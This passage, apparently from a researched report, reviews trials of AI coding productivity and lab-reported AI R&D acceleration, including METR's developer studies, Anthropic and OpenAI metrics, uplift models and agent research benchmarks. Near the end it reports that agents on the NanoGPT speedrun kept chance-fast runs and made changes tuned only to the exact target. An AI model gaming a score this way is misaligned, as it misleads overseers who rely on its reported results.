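Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test these explanations properly. They also say the results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. Rush adds that the study measured only one aspect of productivity, time.

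### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR started a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a programming task with little supervision.

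METR reported a "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers and −4% for the new ones. These figures are changes in completion time, so a minus sign means faster work. The last column of the table shows them as task speedups, where a value above 1 means faster work.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
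| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. It changed from a slowdown to a speedup. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The comparison isn't exact, because six of the original developers did not return.

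Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against claiming that the follow-up proved an 18% productivity boost. Both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

### How reluctance to work without AI broke the design

The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 a growing share of them refused. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI, so the trial probably missed many of the developers AI helped most, which biases the measured speedup downwards.

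Developers who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. This also biases the measured speedup downwards, and the effect can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. AI would cut the total time by about 21%, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial measures a cut of only 5%.

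METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. The pay cut probably increased both kinds of selection and so lowered the estimate further, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection. The difference in pay also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

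Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Counting all of the agent's running time makes AI look slower than it is, while forgetting time spent supervising it makes AI look faster. The quality of the finished work also differed. The time saved understates AI's benefit if developers used it to add more tests and documentation, but overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

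AI also led developers to choose different tasks, which can make time savings look more valuable than they are. In a separate note, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of work. For example, a developer might use AI to build a tool in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the tool is worth two hours of the developer's usual work, the speedup on the task is tenfold but the gain in value is twofold.

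METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, it considers the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

TFD (2026) used the published data to explore how much selection might matter, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across all the developers, AI cut task time by an estimated 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown gains like the largest in the data, which raised the overall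 estimate to about 20%.

TFD uses assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Even so, the true figure could be higher. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a much bigger saving than any TFD estimated from the submitted tasks. The data can't show how common such cases are, because they cover only tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand.

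### Earlier trials that found gains

Most earlier trials found that AI helped, even though their tools were weaker. In 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, built a simple web server about 56% faster than a control group. In 2024, Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speedup on a set task at a company. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers, and Gambacorta and colleagues ran another on everyday programming. The table uses the comparison by Becker and colleagues, who class these tools as less capable than GPT-4, except the one in Paradis's trial, whose model is unknown.

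| Trial | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A simple web server | Time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task | Time | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday company work | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Everyday programming | Lines of code | 55% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Familiar open-source projects | Time on tasks fixed in advance | 19% slower |

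Since weaker tools produced larger gains, the differences must come mostly from who took part, what they worked on and how researchers measured the outcome.

Developers' experience explains part of the difference between METR's result and those of the company trials. The trial by Cui and colleagues took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains were concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable speedup. METR recruited only developers like these senior ones, so its slowdown conflicts less with the company trials than the headline figures suggest.

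AI's effect on speed also depends on the code. Writing a simple web server requires no knowledge of an existing project, and models' training data probably includes many similar programs. A developer working on a million lines of old code has to avoid breaking things that the AI may have no information about. Results also varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

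Counts of pull requests or lines of code can rise without any gain in useful work, because developers may split changes into smaller pieces or accept wordier code. But counts have an advantage over METR's measure, because they include extra tasks that developers take on because those tasks take little effort with AI. Neither method measures the value of the finished software.

In studies without random assignment, the size of the gain depends heavily on what is measured. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that only part of the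 gain in coding productivity at 718 firms reached the finished software, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision when agents were used. Firms and developers chose when to adopt AI in these studies, so the figures are weaker evidence of cause than results from a randomized trial.

Studies also vary widely in what they measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while a typical study used about five. They conclude that AI can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't support a single answer for all settings.

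### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

METR considered several ways to fix its experiment's design. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing their tasks.

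METR tried a version of the last idea in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

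Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. The task is also much closer to AI research than maintaining an open-source project is. But the result measures only the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. The total speedup over working without AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped, which the pilot didn't measure. With Fable 5, people would be 1.8 times as fast as without AI if Opus 4.6 gave no benefit, and about 2.2 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already made them 1.2 times as fast.

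It is also a single task with a clear score, which suits AI better than an open-ended research question does. The method measures human hours, so an agent that runs overnight could save a person time without producing the result any sooner. METR calls the method researcher uplift, but a result for one task is a task speedup in the sense used here.

### What the trials imply for AI research

METR's two open-source trials estimate the effect of AI on task speed for people maintaining code they mostly know well. AI researchers often write short, new programs to test an idea, and the explanations Becker and colleagues found suggest that AI would help more with these. But researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The trials left out most of that work, along with some ordinary parts of a developer's job, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing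 designs.

The effect on research could be much smaller than the task speedup. The researcher in the earlier example spends 40% of the week coding. If AI cut all of that coding time by 18%, METR's estimate for its returning developers, total output would rise by about 8% and, on the example's other assumptions, software progress would speed up by about 4%. A 38% cut, at the favourable end of METR's interval, would raise output by 18% and speed up software progress by about 9%.

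Those figures apply to late-2025 tools, and selection probably makes them too low. They also don't measure r or how far labour can replace experiments, because no trial tracked whether a change in coding speed led to better AI models. The slowdown in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence against a laboratory's claim that its research sped up in 2026. Testing such a claim requires data on the laboratory's own models over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such data instead of a randomized trial.

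## What AI laboratories report about code and research speed

METR could assess Anthropic because the company opened its internal data to outside researchers, which AI laboratories rarely do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The main releases of 2026 are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June) and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

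The published figures range from a 12-fold gain in staff productivity to progress less than twice as fast as before. They measure different steps between writing code and improving a model, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Company and period | Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | Anthropic, from code records |
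| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | Merged lines of code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic, from code records |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Output with AI compared with no AI | About 4 times | 130 research staff, estimating their own gain |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic, with AI rating work records |
| OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Successful 4–8 hour agent tasks in which a person had to intervene | Over half | OpenAI, with an AI classifier |
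| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agent working time per unit of human working time in research | 3.1 | OpenAI, from usage records |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Productivity with AI compared with no AI | About 12 times | Staff, in informal polls |
| Anthropic, since October 2025 | Growth in model capabilities compared with the earlier pace | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

### Code written by AI

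Anthropic's figure of over 80% covers lines merged into production. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the production share was in the low single digits.

AI's share of code is a poor guide to how much it speeds up programming. A programmer who used to spend an hour writing a hundred lines might now spend an hour asking an AI for the same lines and checking them. AI would have written 100% of the code, but the task would take just as long, a speedup of 1.

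Lines merged per person is a more informative measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa points out that this figure is a mean, which a few very heavy users of AI could raise, although Anthropic calls it the output of a typical engineer. The denominator is the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months.

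Together, the two figures suggest that lines of code are a poor measure of work. If output per person rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what each contributor merged before, yet engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't trace all of Claude's code and that the remaining 20% includes automatically generated files. It also considers the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

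The amount of code could rise even if its quality fell. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and a successful session may produce something of little value to the company.

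### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all research, including work that produces no code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no person involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

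Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that 26% of its AI research and development was at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

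Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research became 26% faster. If Claude took over 26% of the work without needing supervision, and nothing else changed, researchers could do about 35% more in the same time. The gain would be smaller if they had to supervise Claude, and larger if AI also helped with the other 74%. The index also doesn't measure whether the work Claude leads is the work that limits progress.

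OpenAI made the broader claim in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, which excluded tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

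The use of agents at OpenAI grew much faster than their independence. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents' total running time in the research organisation was less than human working time before June, but 3.1 times human working time by mid-August. High-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote.

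OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, and the number per researcher in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. This would be better evidence of faster research than code output is if the company's compute had not also grown a lot over the same period. As with the historical record, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from extra labour and how much from extra chips.

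Agent time is even harder to compare between companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. This figure covers the whole company, while OpenAI's figure of 3.1 covers its research organisation, so the two don't show that Anthropic automated more. An agent-hour also isn't equivalent to a human hour, because an agent can spend much of its time on failed attempts.

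### What researchers say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trial had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

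In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's most capable internal model as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The three polls covered different models and probably different groups of people, so the results of 4, 6 and 12 aren't directly comparable.

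METR gives little weight to such answers. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also dismissed the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

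A 12-fold estimate may also count tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long. The fixes were useful, but probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

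### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Code output avoids some of the problems with self-estimates because nobody has to guess it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa calculated how much researcher uplift an eightfold rise in code would imply. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning and discussion, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. The simplest version of his model is:

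U = M^s

U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he considers it very uncertain. The next table applies his formula to other shares. The last column raises the uplift to the power of 0.55, an exponent for research labour that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt. Compute has the remaining 0.45.

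| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift | Overall R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Uplift is above 2 if coding took more than a third of researchers' time, so a survey of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would narrow the estimate considerably.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution σ between coding and other research work is 1. The earlier example of a researcher who spends 40% of the week coding implicitly assumed a σ of 0, meaning that the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. That is why even instant coding gave an uplift of only about 1.7. But fixed proportions don't fit an eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became instant, the researcher could at most double the other work, and would need only twice as much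 code.

Kwa therefore calculated how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times the code, using a range of values for σ. He assumed that researchers divide their time in the way that achieves the most.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
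| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other research work. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so they must have gained an enormous coding speedup to produce eight times as much code. That speedup freed most of their coding time for other things. If code can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding and need a much smaller speedup. The stability is partly luck, because σ, which measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other, has almost no effect on the estimate when code output has grown about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to 8.

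AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa's next version separates the two and sets the high-stakes speedup to the cube root of the low-stakes speedup. If low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, the speedups would be 9.4 for low-stakes code and 2.1 for high-stakes code, and the uplift would be 2.33. If it took up 30%, the uplift would be 2.66. Both uplifts are lower than 2.83 but still above 2.

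### Whether the extra code is worth as much

All these versions treat a new line of code as equivalent to an old one of the same kind. Kwa gives three reasons to doubt this.

First, AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and their changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. The version with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than this, because most of Anthropic's code already came from AI when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since. This is a good argument, but he acknowledges that code may become more bloated when people no longer have time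 to read it.

Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and the researcher considers it only just worth doing, then work that would take an hour by hand is worth about a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of normal coding. Even thousands of lines of such code would therefore add little to research.

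Kwa's third doubt is whether people allocate their time well, as this reasoning assumes. Working with coding agents can be fun, and METR's trial found that developers kept using AI even when it slowed them down. Kwa thinks that result is partly due to inexperience, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic. But he expects the waste from poor choices to grow as AI makes code easier to produce, whereas the effect of wordiness would be closer to a constant factor.

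Nate Rush, also at METR, commented on a draft that these problems could compound. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The table applies Kwa's simplest formula to his guess, assuming half of research time is spent coding.

| Assumption about the extra code | Effective growth in code | Researcher uplift | Overall R&D speedup |
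|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as before | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's guess | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Data from outside the laboratories suggest an even larger discount. In the MIT and Wharton study of GitHub developers, agents increased lines of code 8.4-fold, nearly the same increase as at Anthropic, but increased software releases by only 20%. If Anthropic's research output had grown only as much as those releases, researcher uplift would be 1.2 and the overall R&D speedup about 1.1.

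That is probably too low for Anthropic, because a research team writes a lot of code to run an experiment once and never releases it as software. But the study gives good reason not to infer eight times the output from eight times the lines of code. A reader of Kwa's note raised the similar problem that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

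Part of the gain is lost when people have to check the code. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews and more revisions at firms that used agents, and Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its code output grew. The company now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

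Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he considers a value below 2 unlikely. Rush's guess seems at least as plausible because so much of the increase disappears in the GitHub data. However, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. A range of about 1.5 to 3 for mid-2026 reflects the evidence better than any single figure.

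### How a fourfold gain fits with less than a doubling

In April 2026, a month after its staff estimated a fourfold gain, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company reported that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic treats a doubling attributable to AI as a threshold for concern.

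Kwa answers that the staff in the survey estimated researcher uplift, while the card addresses a threshold for overall R&D speedup, which also depends on compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.52. The staff's estimate of 4 would give a speedup of about 2.1, so the company would be below the threshold if the staff overestimated even modestly.

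But 1.77 is not "well short of" 2. Anthropic did not publish its method, so outsiders can't tell why its estimate was lower. It may have assumed a smaller uplift. It may also have counted progress from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't directly increase. If training compute supplied half of past progress and kept supplying it at the same rate, research running 1.77 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the overall pace, research would have to run three times as fast, which would take an uplift of more than 7.

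The card required the doubling to be sustained, and in April staff had only recently begun to use Mythos Preview. Researchers had done much of the work behind that spring's models with weaker tools, so a fourfold uplift in March, if real, would show up in finished models only later.

Kwa does not find the gap reassuring, because a laboratory's research could speed up a lot before reaching this threshold. He estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's exponents increases research input 1.6-fold a year by itself. If compute grew eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.52, research would run about five times as fast as before. Only a factor of two would count towards the threshold, since the rest would come from the added compute.

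### METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's estimates had risen by the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October.

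METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR concludes that their capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

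This approach measures progress directly, so it avoids the many assumptions needed to link lines of code to better models. But progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. According to Infobae, METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR stresses that this share is very uncertain. If it is correct, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is nearly a doubling.

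Working backwards from METR's speedup of 1.7 gives a rough check on the staff polls. On Greenblatt's exponent, that speedup corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.7, or about 5 if growth in training compute supplied half of earlier progress and continued unchanged. Both are well below the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October. The comparison is loose because METR's figure averages over a year in which the tools kept improving, while staff rated only the latest tool.

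The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes several of these models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace did not otherwise change. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but there are only a few of them, and the public can't examine their scores.

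The 1.9 figure could also be misleading as a measure of research speed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and laboratories can train models on such tasks more readily than on open-ended ones. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, so that any return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR mentions both possibilities, and also that its estimate may be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

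Still, the finding surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a large one, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra, commenting on her METR colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

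A doubling of the pace is much stronger evidence that AI helps research than any count of code. It does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing all year. Staff told METR that progress still came mainly from people using AI, not from AI working alone. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

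### Figures that would make the reports usable

The published series indicate that agents at both companies went from a minor aid to a large part of daily research within about a year, and that people still choose the direction of the work. The series can't show which company is ahead, because each counts different work in a different group of employees. They also can't give a reliable growth rate for researcher uplift.

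Some of the missing data should be easy to collect. Records of how researchers divided their time before 2025 and divide it now would test two of Kwa's assumptions at once. For instance, if the share of their time spent coding had fallen from 50% to 17%, σ between coding and other work would be about 0.5, and if it had risen to 83%, σ would be about 2. Programmers could also compare unlabeled samples of old and new code to see how many lines each needed for the same function. Measuring how much merged code was still in use three months later would help identify the part that was barely useful.

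Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories and what share of technical advances AI produces. Data on efficiency growth would separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, which capability scores combine. AI's share of advances is a closer measure of research output than its share of code or working time, but someone would have to decide what counts as an advance and how to credit those made jointly by a person and an AI system.

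OpenAI and Anthropic both now use Epoch AI's classifications of research work, which is a start towards common definitions. OpenAI argues that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly and let outside evaluators verify them. Publishing the same measures each quarter, including for unreleased models, would help more than adding new measures, because a change in definition can be mistaken for a change in speed.

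Commercial secrecy limits how far outsiders can check these reports. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers to accelerate too. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold capability scores and their dates. Others could use those to check the 1.9-fold estimate without learning how Anthropic achieved the speedup.

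## Tests of AI systems on research tasks and research judgment

According to the laboratories' own figures, AI is doing a growing share of research work, while people still decide what that work should be. Tests that compare AI with people can separately measure how well each carries out research once someone has set the goal and how well each judges which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. On some tasks with a quick automatic score, AI systems now beat skilled people by a wide margin, though in the best-measured case their advantage disappears after a few thousand dollars of effort. There is less evidence on judgment, and it is less favourable to AI.

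### Research tasks with a fixed score

METR published RE-Bench, an early test of this kind, in November 2024. It has seven machine learning tasks, such as speeding up a training script, each with a numerical score. METR compared AI agents with 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. The best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

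The agents quickly found a few improvements and then stalled, while people kept making progress. Those agents are long out of date, but the pattern matters for takeoff forecasts because an automated laboratory would need agents that keep improving their results over weeks or months. A high score after two hours is weak evidence that agents could run one.

In another task of this type, Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

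The factor of 52 depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because every model started from the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a month, so the result doesn't rule out people overtaking Claude when given more time, as they did with AI agents on RE-Bench. Experts have also spent far more effort on the code that laboratories use for their largest training runs, which leaves fewer easy gains.

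### What more spending buys from agents and from people

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring that crossover by an agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than humans for the same spending on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones. The agent's costs include both inference compute and the experiments it runs.

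METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, so agents had to improve code that many capable people had already worked on.

To work out the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR used an AI judge to estimate the hours behind the other contributions, then raised those estimates by 58% because the judge's estimates for the six improvements had been too low. This came to about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

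METR then let six models work alone, starting from a March 2026 version of the code. Each had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, and the other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The next table shows the returns for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, calculated from METR's published crossing points and final score.

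| Spending | Speedup by Claude Opus 4.8 | Speedup by people at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | About 1.5% | 4% |

The last $6,700 spent on the agent gained about 0.2 percentage points, while the same amount spent on people would have gained 2.7. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can reach only some of the apples on a tree. It picks the low ones faster and more cheaply than a person could, but running it again doesn't help much because the remaining apples are too high. In this model, better agents are valuable mainly because they reach higher branches. A companion note by METR (2026) gives some reason to think that newer models do this, reaching some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

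The agents' raw results overstated their gains. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast by chance. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code.

Some of the gains that survived were also of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to merge. GPT-5.5 rewrote how training data reaches the chips, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the changes. But the agents mostly adjusted existing settings, and a few of their changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target, worked only because they were tuned to that exact target.

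The horizon depends heavily on the price of human progress. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's price is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the time people spend thinking about what to try. One contributor, with 18 records, reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion, or about 28 hours per record. That is slightly more than the average of about 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the work itself. Including this time would roughly double the human price and raise Opus 4.8's horizon to about $7,000, which is still only about 3% of METR's $250,000 estimate for the value of people's labour on the contest.

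The human side of the study also provides evidence on r. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for another 1% improvement stayed about the same. In the law of motion, this implies a β near 0 and therefore a very high r. The pattern covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate, so the steady labour requirement may hide the fact that ideas were getting harder to find.

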